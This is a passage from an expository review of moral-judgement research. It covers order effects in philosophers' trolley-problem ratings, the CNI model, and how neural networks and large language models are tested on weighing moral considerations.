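People show order effects too, and training in philosophy does not seem to prevent them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields and people outside universities. Their best-known scenarios involve a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a person into its path. Some participants saw Push first and others saw Switch first. They rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

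| Group | Rated both actions the same, Switch first | Rated both actions the same, Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People tend to condemn Push whether they see it before or after Switch, but they tend to accept Switch if they see it first and condemn it if they see it after Push. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argue in *Order effects in moral judgment* that this asymmetry is general, and that order affects judgements only of actions people normally accept, and only when these come immediately after an action people reject.

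The philosopher Regina Rini found it puzzling that the order of cases affected philosophers' judgements. Peter Singer wouldn't need to work out whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but give nothing to the distant poor, because he has been answering that question for decades. Philosophers who know the trolley cases should likewise be able to say what they have always thought, whatever order the cases come in. Perhaps those who shifted had never formed a settled view.

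In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch together with either Push or Drop, a new case in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the scenario.

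On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, the average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second. The ratings of Push and Drop changed less, from 5.5 to 5.2 for Push and from 4.8 to 4.3 for Drop. These smaller changes suggest that the asymmetry is a matter of degree. The share of people who rated Push and Switch the same was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. The enforced delay roughly doubled the time people took but did not reduce the order effect. The effect was also no smaller among people who were familiar with the cases, claimed expertise on them, or claimed to have held a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated Push and Switch the same rose from 26% to 56%, compared with 42% to 52% among the other philosophers, though that difference between the groups could be chance.

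Judgements can reasonably depend on the order of information. Horne and Livengood, in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish a real effect of order from updating, in which someone learns something from the first case and sensibly applies it to the second. They also point out that order can be evidence, since a smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile. Updating is unlikely to explain order effects in experts who have known both trolley cases for years. It can't explain them in a trained MCC, because the model's weights no longer change.

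### Do principles follow the verdicts?

After the scenarios, participants in the 2012 experiment answered a question about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. The doctrine is the standard explanation of why Switch might be acceptable and Push not. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of scenarios favoured the same response, the figures were 70% and 28%. He concludes that order influences some philosophers' verdicts, and that they then choose a principle to fit those verdicts.

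Jeremy Pierce, a particularist, commented that finding a principle to fit one's judgements about cases is what particularists recommend. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle chosen afterwards might still be true, but that these philosophers' judgements depended on something they would not accept as a reason.

The finding would support Churchland's picture of moral judgement as a skill that comes before any rules, but it has not replicated well. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first. This difference was well within chance and in the opposite direction from the original finding. The 2015 experiment differed from the original in several ways, including the reflection condition, and only 66 of its philosophers were in circumstances close to the original. However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' views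 on whether harming someone face to face is worse depended on whether they had seen Push or Drop. The effect of order on verdicts is therefore much better established than its effect on principles.

### Why this is only loosely like the network

The trolley experiments vary the order of whole scenarios, each with its own verdict, whereas the MCC's problem concerns the order of phrases within one scenario. If the MCC's context units start each case in the same state, judging Push first cannot affect its verdict on Switch.

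If the program failed to reset the hidden units between cases, the toy network would produce an asymmetry like the human one. After a killing, its first hidden unit stays at about 0.86 and takes about 1.7 off the score at the start of the next case. A case without a killing leaves the unit at zero and does not affect the next one. But this asymmetry would come from leftover activity, without any comparison between the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspect that people change their rating of Switch partly because they want to be consistent, which requires noticing that the two cases are alike. That is closer to how someone might revise a verdict after hearing about Thomson's violinist, which the MCC cannot do.

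### Order within a single case

*Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* (Leloup, Meert and Samson, 2018) offers a closer parallel. In one of its 64 stories, Steve puts a heavy box on a shelf above Nathan. Steve thinks either that the shelf will break or that it will hold, and it either breaks and hurts Nathan or holds. Two of the four versions are mixed: attempted harm, where Steve expects the shelf to break but it holds, and accidental harm, where he expects it to hold but it breaks. For each version, the researchers put either Steve's belief or the outcome last. The text then disappeared, and participants had four seconds to choose a punishment from 0 to 6.

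The 37 people included in the analysis gave attempted harm an average punishment of 3.31 when the bad intention came last and 3.02 when the harmless outcome came last. They gave accidental harm 1.50 when the injury came last and 1.32 when the innocent belief came last, a difference just short of statistical significance. Order made no reliable difference when intention and outcome matched. This recency effect was concentrated in mixed cases, as it was in the toy network.

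Many other mechanisms would produce the same pattern, so the pattern isn't strong evidence that people work like recurrent networks. Participants may have assumed that whatever came last was the point of the story. Putting the belief after the outcome also reverses the order of events, which might change how people understand them.

The size of the order effect is a more demanding test for a model. Changing Steve's intention moved the average punishment by 2.9 points and changing the outcome moved it by 1.2, but changing the order moved it by no more than 0.3, so people were responding mostly to the facts. A network that reversed its verdict whenever two motives swapped places would be far more sensitive to order than people were.

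Jean Piaget found that young children judge an action by its outcome and take intentions into account only when they are older. His stories always gave the intention first and the outcome last, and Leloup and colleagues report that some researchers have therefore attributed part of his result to recency. Recency may also explain the error that Guarini's 2006 network made about revenge. A modeller could settle the question as the psychologists did, by reversing the order, provided that the network was trained on cases in both orders.

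The order of information can also affect professionals' judgement within a single case. Leloup and colleagues cite a mock trial in which judges watched three testimonies about a road accident, one against the defendant and two in favour. The judges convicted less often when an independent eyewitness for the defence came last.

### How people weigh an action against its consequences

Order effects show that people's judgements of mixed cases can shift a little, but they don't show how people weigh the components. Studying that requires varying the components independently, as Veljko Dubljević, Sebastian Sattler and Eric Racine did in *Deciphering Moral Intuition* (PLOS ONE, 2018). In two experiments, with 528 and 786 participants, they varied whether the agent, the deed and the consequences in a story were good or bad. They also surveyed 141 philosophers. The deed had the largest effect when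 the stakes were low, and the consequences had the largest effect when the stakes were high.

This rules out a program that gives deeds in general one fixed weight and consequences in general another, whatever the stakes, but it is compatible with a program that gives each phrase its own fixed weight. If a lost wallet scores −1, a death −10 and a lie −3, the lie matters more than the wallet and less than the death, although none of the numbers changes.

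A change in the effect of the deed itself would be evidence against fixed weights. If lying lowers an action's rating by three points at low stakes and by one point at high stakes, the higher stakes have weakened the lie's effect, and the rating is not a simple sum of the effects of the lie and the stakes. To test this, an experimenter needs two settings that differ only in the stakes. If each level used a different story, something else in the story could explain the difference.

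In 2017, the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues published a different approach, the CNI model, named after three influences on a choice: consequences, norms and a general preference for inaction. In an ordinary trolley case, someone who refuses to push may be following a norm against killing or may prefer to do nothing. To separate these, the researchers use four versions of each dilemma, in which a norm either forbids or requires the action and the action does either more good than harm or more harm than good.

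The model assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability $C$. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability $N$. If they do neither, they refrain from acting with probability $I$. When a norm forbids an action with larger benefits than costs, the probability that they act is

$$P(\text{act}) = C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

In an example with invented values, Anna has $C = 0.3$, $N = 0.5$ and $I = 0.5$, and Ben has $C = 0.3$, $N = 0$ and $I = 0.75$. The table shows how likely each is to act.

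| The norm | Benefits compared with costs | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the action | Larger | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Forbids the action | Smaller | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Requires the action | Larger | 0.825 | 0.475 |
| Requires the action | Smaller | 0.525 | 0.175 |

Anna and Ben behave identically whenever the norm forbids the action, even though Ben gives norms no weight. They differ only in the other two versions. A similar separation is hard to make with the MCC's vocabulary, because killing is both an action and the breach of a norm, allowing to die is an omission, and no phrase describes an action that a norm requires.

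The model has its own weakness, because the order of its steps affects how important each influence appears. If the norm came first and consequences second, $N = 0.35$ and $C = 0.46$, with $I$ still at 0.5, would predict exactly the same four probabilities for Anna, so nobody could tell from her choices which order was right. Yet norms look stronger than consequences in the original order and weaker in the reversed order.

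The CNI model also handles mixed cases differently from the MCC. The MCC combines considerations on both sides into a single output, whereas in the CNI model one influence, selected by chance, determines each choice. Averages over many people could look much the same under both models.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments tests the MCC, which learned its verdicts from Guarini and not from a sample of people.

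In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra trained a small, two-layer transformer on answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. It reached 77% accuracy. This result is best compared with the highest accuracy possible, which is below 100% because people disagree. If 70% of people choose one option in a dilemma, a model that always predicts the popular choice will be right 70% of the time, and no model can do better without further information about the individuals.

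For the MCC, an experimenter could ask many people whether each of several hundred short cases is permissible, with each person judging only a few. The targets could then reflect disagreement. If "permissible" counts as 1 and "impermissible" as −1, and a proportion $p$ of people call a case permissible, the average verdict is $2p - 1$, so a case that 70% permit would have a target of 0.4 instead of 1. The wording of the question would affect people's answers. In a second experiment by Leloup and colleagues, people gave accidental harm an average punishment of 1.59 if they had first rated how wrong some actions were, and 2.36 if they rated punishment first.

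The experimenter would train the recurrent network, a feedforward network and the adding program on some of the cases, then compare their predictions for the rest, especially the mixed ones. Training on subcases would also require people's verdicts on the unfinished cases.

The order of motives would provide a separate test. The experimenter could train several copies of the recurrent network on cases in which each pair of motives appears in only one order, then present the reversed versions to both the networks and new participants. The adding program predicts no change. The recurrent networks would have to predict which cases shift, in which direction and by how much, without having been trained on people's judgements of the reversed cases. The experiment would need about 390 participants for each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of ten percentage points in a single closely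 divided case at the usual 5% significance level.

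## Networks trained on large bodies of text

Guarini's network was trained on only a few dozen verdicts. Researchers now usually start with a large network already trained on ordinary text. They either train it a little further on moral cases (fine-tuning) or ask it directly for a judgement.

### What general text supplies

In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. Elman's network learned to separate nouns from verbs this way, with a vocabulary of only 29 words. A network trained on billions of sentences learns much finer distinctions, and its activations for "to save a drowning stranger" already resemble those for "rescue". The builder doesn't have to list the morally relevant features in advance. Descriptions in ordinary language can also express degree, which the MCC's vocabulary could not.

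Most of these networks are transformers, which use attention instead of context units. The network computes three vectors for each word $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the word's query with the key of every word $j$, converts the results into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to blend the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

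Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. When the network processes "in self-defence", it can use information from "kills" directly, whether the two are three words apart or three hundred. It doesn't have to preserve information about the killing through a long series of updates to a small memory, as the MCC must.

However, irrelevant words can draw attention away from an important one. Suppose "kills" has a score of 2 and two other words have a score of 0. Its share of the attention is $e^2/(e^2+2)$, or 79%. Adding twenty words about the weather, each with a score of 0, reduces that share to 25%. Training can prevent this by raising the score for "kills" to 6, which gives it 95% even in the longer story. But the network has to learn which words need high scores, and a consideration can still get lost among irrelevant details.

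Some of the MCC's other limits remain. Attention by itself ignores word order, so builders add a code for each position, and most chatbots process each word using only the words before it. The same facts in a different order can therefore still produce a different verdict. Attention also doesn't guarantee systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. No design can make a network learn how much weight to give self-defence relative to the suffering of bystanders if nothing in its data settles the matter. General text helps with this because it includes many court reports, advice columns and novels in which people judge mixed cases.

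A user can also describe two cases to a language model at once, such as Thomson's violinist and a pregnancy after rape, and ask how they differ, which the MCC's vocabulary did not allow.

Pretraining has a serious drawback for the debate about particularism, because the text explicitly states moral rules, such as "killing is wrong", and contains centuries of argument about them. A network trained on it may judge well, but that wouldn't show that anyone could learn to do so from cases alone.

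### The first moral classifiers built on text

In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues reported a "moral direction" in a pretrained language model. They collected the model's internal vectors for short descriptions of actions and applied principal component analysis to them, as Guarini had done with his hidden units. The first component roughly separated things people should do from things they shouldn't, and an action's position along this component correlated with people's ratings.

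This direction did not come from training on verdicts, as Guarini's first component did, so the network must have learned the distinction from the text. But a position along it, like the MCC's single output, doesn't distinguish a painful conflict from a trivial act.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that changed the internal activity of 14 open-weight models instead of only plotting it. The output of individual attention units was copied from one version of a sentence into a slightly different version. In every model, doing this with some units shifted the moral answer. The paper's opening example is a small mixed case, stealing medicine for a dying child, where a model may complete the sentence with "justified" instead of "wrong".

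Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was the best-known moral classifier of this period. Its training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contained 1.75 million human judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Guarini's training set had 59 cases. Delphi was 98.1% accurate on questions with two possible answers. Critics objected that it presented the opinions of one group at one time as correct. A successor, ClarifyDelphi, learned to ask for missing context before a judgement, which is sensible when one more fact could turn the description into a mixed case.

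Moral Stories, a dataset that Emelin and colleagues published in 2021, is closer to Guarini's format. Each story gives a social norm, a situation, an intention, an action and a consequence. In their tests, a classifier identified the right actions 84% of the time from the action alone, and 99% of the time when it also received the norm, the context and the consequence.

### Small edits that reverse the right answer

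A classifier's 99% accuracy doesn't show what it is responding to. Fitzgerald (2024) investigated this in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* using contrast sets, which are test cases made by slightly changing existing ones. He worked through the first 333 rows of Moral Stories and used a classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The classifier was 99.55% accurate on 2,000 unedited test stories.

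In the most important set, Fitzgerald edited each story to reverse its correct label. In one story, a child gives classmates cigarettes, and Fitzgerald changed them to candy cigarettes. In another, a man calls an ambulance for a small cut from a nail, and Fitzgerald made the nail rusty. He describes the smallest edits as three to five words long, although "rusty" is one word and some edits added several clauses.

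| What Fitzgerald changed | Stories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 35 | 71% |
| Behaviour | 107 | 51% |
| Occupation | 15 | 53% |
| Object | 23 | 26% |
| Other wording | 6 | 33% |
| All label-reversing edits | 188 | 52% |

The classifier's score of 52% means that it changed its answer in about half of the stories. A classifier that ignored the edits would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, so the score is not evidence of guessing. It did worst on objects, getting only 6 of 23 right, though with so few stories the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 48%. Fitzgerald suggests that the classifier learned from the training stories to look for settings and behaviour and to treat objects as interchangeable.

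The examples Fitzgerald prints suggest another explanation. In all five original stories, a right action turns out well or a wrong one turns out badly. In several of the edited stories, the action and its result no longer match. The man with the rusty nail is now right to call the ambulance, but the crew is still annoyed with him and he still feels embarrassed. A classifier that had learned to infer the quality of the action from its result would get this wrong even if it had also learned why rust matters. The classifier may have failed because it had seen few such mixed cases. However, Fitzgerald writes that the training data combined good and bad actions with both kinds of consequence, which would count against this explanation. Running the edited stories without their consequences would help to settle the question.

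Some of his labels are also debatable. A small cut from a rusty nail calls for a tetanus shot, but many people would still think an ambulance excessive. Fitzgerald wrote the edits and chose the labels himself, without collecting other people's judgements, so some of the classifier's answers that count as errors may be reasonable.

He also made edits that should not change the label. Adding a direct moral comment, as in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space", reduced accuracy to 77%. Subtler slanting reduced it to 59%. Replacing the social norm with a misleading or irrelevant one had almost no effect, and accuracy was 98%. Changing the characters' names or genders had no effect across 324 stories. This last result improves on Guarini's early network, which may have been biased about Jack and Jill.

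These numbers come from one small classifier and don't show how well today's language models perform. Since then, researchers have mostly switched from testing classifiers that return only a label to asking general-purpose models for reasons as well as verdicts. The results are considerably better, although irrelevant wording still causes some problems.

### Do fine-tuned models only match similar cases?

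Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, examined what language models learn from fine-tuning on moral data. In one task, the models had to name the moral foundation behind a situation, a broad category such as fairness or authority. "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both belong under authority, although the sentences have almost nothing else in common.

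BERT, a language model from 2018, learned its training examples well but did much worse on new ones. Liu and colleagues then increased the training set in steps from 1,000 to 210,000 examples. Accuracy on new situations didn't improve on one of their two benchmarks and improved only slightly on the other. On a comparison task, deciding whether a film review is positive, accuracy rose towards 100%. The tasks aren't fully comparable, because people agree much more about whether a review is positive than about which moral foundation a situation involves. More data can't bring accuracy close to 100% if annotators often disagree.

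Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to produce moral judgements. For each new situation, they took a sample of training situations and ranked them by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to its representation of the new one, giving more weight to examples the model had learned well. The model favoured the judgements attached to the more similar half of the sample for between 97% and 99.8% of new situations. They conclude that the models generalise mainly to cases that resemble their training cases in wording and ordinary meaning.

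That would be a problem for mixed cases, where adding one clause to a description can reverse the verdict. But almost any learner that treats similar cases similarly would pass the test, including one that had grasped exactly the right moral similarities. The study also excludes every situation with more than one moral foundation, as noted in its limitations section, so it doesn't test how the models combine considerations.

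### A norm for each side

*Explainable Ethical Assessment on Human Behaviors by Generating Conflicting Social Norms* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called ClarityEthic. For any action, it writes one rationale in favour and one against, then condenses each into a social norm. When someone stays silent about a crime, the supporting norm is "It is bad to be a snitch" and the opposing norm is "It is good to speak up against crimes".

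Sun and colleagues built their system from three copies of T5, a mid-sized language model. They trained one to write rationales, using examples from ChatGPT, another to turn rationales into norms, and a third to score the action. They also trained the system to produce similar norms for actions that fall under the same norm, such as being honest with friends and lying to them, and different norms for unrelated actions.

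On Moral Stories, ClarityEthic classified 83.8% of actions correctly. The best ordinary fine-tuned model in the comparison reached 81.8%, and the best prompted language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, reached 80.1%. These scores are for classifying actions without their consequences, so they are comparable with the earlier figure of 84% but not with the 99%.

The system produces reasons on both sides but doesn't weigh them. The scorer's only input is the action, so the two norms have no influence on the verdict they are meant to explain. The scores for the silent witness are 0.955 in support and 0.995 against. Two high scores could represent a strong conflict, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the scores capture moral intensity, but they offer only examples as evidence.

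Sun and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea that does use the reasons. They prompted existing models to set out a supporting and an opposing path and choose the better one. This raised accuracy on Moral Stories for two older models, from 72.5% to 78.1% for ChatGPT and from 75.2% to 78.0% for GPT-4o.

### Tests that vary several factors

To find out how a model combines considerations, an experimenter has to change them one at a time within the same story. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses 50 scenarios written by GPT-4, each in eight versions, for 400 items in all. The versions cover every combination of three factors: whether a harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it.

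The MCC's phrases could not express the first factor at all. In one scenario, an architect renovates a park, so the neighbourhood cannot use it for a while. A few words determine whether this loss is avoidable or would happen anyway because of a city order.

One hundred people rated the items from ten of the scenarios. They found actions less permissible when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable, and avoidability had more than twice the effect. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed the same pattern. Neither the people nor the models judged causing harm more harshly than allowing it. In Guarini's training cases, by contrast, this difference determines the verdict, but the scenarios in the experiment involved only mild harms.

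GPT-4 had trouble distinguishing means from side effects when it wrote the scenarios, so Fränken and colleagues had to generate the two kinds separately. It responded correctly to the difference when it judged the finished stories, perhaps because they state it with the words "as a means to". The analysis estimates one effect for each factor and none for combinations. A program that only adds up the factors' separate effects could reproduce that pattern, so the result doesn't show whether one factor changes the weight that people or models give another, although the design would allow a test of this.

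Newer experiments also vary quantities. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) changes the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed from 1:10 to 10:1 and holds everything else constant. With written dilemmas, most models became steadily more likely to act as the ratio improved. LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of acting rose from about 0.1 to about 0.6. When the same dilemmas were presented as images, the ratio often had less effect. Since the models could weigh numbers in text, this looks more like a failure to extract the relevant information from the images than a different set of values.

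*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varies the severity of a crime and how close the wrongdoer is to the person deciding whether to report it. The models favoured reporting more when the crime was severe and less when the two people were close. Earlier research found both tendencies in people, but this study had no human participants, so it can't show whether the models balance loyalty and severity as people do.

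Adding consequences to a description is the nearest equivalent to Guarini's compound cases. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared models' judgements of the same dilemmas with and without added consequences. The consequences changed DeepSeek-V3.2's decision in 12% of 98 dilemmas. Across the models tested, agreement with people's quick judgements ranged from 62% to 88%. We can't tell whether 12% is too low, too high or about right without knowing how many people would also have changed their minds.

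A model may also give the considerations the same relative weights as people and still look very different. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, larger models agree closely with the overall human preferences in the Moral Machine experiment, but their preferences are far more extreme. Suppose the considerations in a dilemma add up to a score $S$, and the probability of choosing the first option is

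$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-kS}}$$

When the balance of considerations is $S = 0.4$ and decisiveness is $k = 1$, 60% of people choose the option. A model with the same $S$ but $k = 10$ chooses it 98% of the time. Part of this difference may be an artefact of comparing one model with many people, because each person in a group that splits 60 to 40 could be as consistent as the model.

### Noticing a consideration and weighing it

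When a model rates an action as acceptable that people condemn, it may have failed to detect a consideration or given it less weight than people do. Suppose that mentioning a broken promise lowers people's ratings by an average of two points and a model's by one. The model may give the promise half the weight that people do in every story, or it may give it full weight in half of the stories and fail to detect it in the rest. Comparing the ratings story by story would distinguish these possibilities. So would adding a sentence that points out the promise, since that should help only a model that had failed to detect it.

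In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) scored the two abilities separately. Six models and a group of lay people listed the morally relevant features of a case, divided 100 points among those features by importance, gave reasons and reached a conclusion. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs. The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. The second used 12 new cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant details and avoided loaded words such as "steal". It also added professional philosophers. In the table, "same" means no statistically significant difference from lay people.

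| Model | Noticing, published cases | Noticing, new cases | Weighting, published cases | Weighting, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Better | Same | Better | Same |
| o1 | Better | Same | Better | Same |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Better | Worse | Better | Worse |
| DeepSeek V3 | Better | Worse | Same | Same |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Same | Worse | Same | Worse |
| Llama 3.3 | Same | Same | Same | Same |

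The differences are smaller than they may sound. GPT-4o's best result for noticing means that raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time, while Claude's worst result means they would do so about 41% of the time. The human answers also had an advantage, because Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several human answers for each case but used each model's first answer. The philosophers did no better than anyone else.

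Participants' scores for noticing and weighting mostly move together in the table, which may be a result of the procedure. Each participant weighted its own list, so one that left out an important feature couldn't weight it properly either. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend giving every participant the same list at each stage. The experiment therefore supports the claim that several models of early 2025 missed relevant facts in cluttered stories, but it provides much weaker evidence about whether they would have weighed those facts differently from people.

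*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) places an unrelated, emotionally charged sentence before a moral scenario. The scenarios come partly from a set of 687 clear cases and 680 dilemmas in which both options break some moral rule. The added sentence can shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even in clear cases. Because it gives no reason to favour either option, the shift is a failure to ignore irrelevant information, not a disagreement about values.

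The largest test of moral reasoning about several considerations is *MoReBench* (2025). It has 1,000 scenarios, for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning. A model meets some criteria by identifying a particular consideration, and others by explaining how considerations interact or making reasonable trade-offs between them. For 500 of the scenarios, an automated judge applied the criteria to the reasoning that 14 models from 2025 wrote before answering.

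On average, the models met 52.7% of the criteria for identifying considerations and 47.9% of those for integrating them. GPT-5 scored 55.9% and 51.5%. Qwen3-235B was the best model on both, with 69.1% and 65.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32.1% and 26.9%. All 14 models scored lower on integration. But a model can't integrate a consideration that it hasn't mentioned, so some gap would appear even if weighing considerations caused no extra difficulty. The companies behind several models also release only summaries of the models' reasoning, and a summary can leave out a point that was in the full reasoning.

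Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, attribute the low scores more to the test than to the models. They asked newer models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had done. In 100 cases, GPT-5.4's criteria covered 88% of the philosophers' points and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 89%. The models' essays on the same cases had covered only about 70%. So these models can usually identify what the philosophers thought relevant, but they don't include all of it in an answer.

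This is encouraging, but the measure may be too easy to satisfy. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough for a phone, covered 81%, but its essays scored 54%. A long list of sensible questions about harm, honesty and the people affected will match many criteria in almost any dilemma. Comparing each list with the philosophers' criteria for a different case would show how much of the 89% comes from such generic points.

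Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own standards, often because they combined several requirements. After two language models rewrote these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. GPT-5.4 went from 70% to 90%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 73% to 90%. Easier criteria will raise scores, and both models that did the rewriting were among those tested. But Zhu and Lazar are right that an essay can reason well without making a point exactly as one philosopher would have put it.

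The low scores of 2025 are therefore poor evidence that current models overlook moral considerations, especially as models stronger than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have appeared since. It is less clear how well models weigh those considerations. A model can meet a criterion by discussing the trade-off between loyalty and honesty, whichever of them it favours and by however much, so two models that reach opposite verdicts can both score 90%.

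Zhu and Lazar regret the lack of a human score on the same task, which would make these percentages easier to interpret. MoReBench offers a close substitute in essays of about 500 words that experts wrote on 30 of the cases. Those meant to be of high quality averaged 0.53 for one conclusion and 0.55 for the opposite one. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as the description of the scoring implies, these essays do no better than many of the models. But the printed formula gives scores from −1 to 1, and on that scale 0.53 means meeting about 77% of the criteria by weight, which would put the experts well ahead of most models of 2025.
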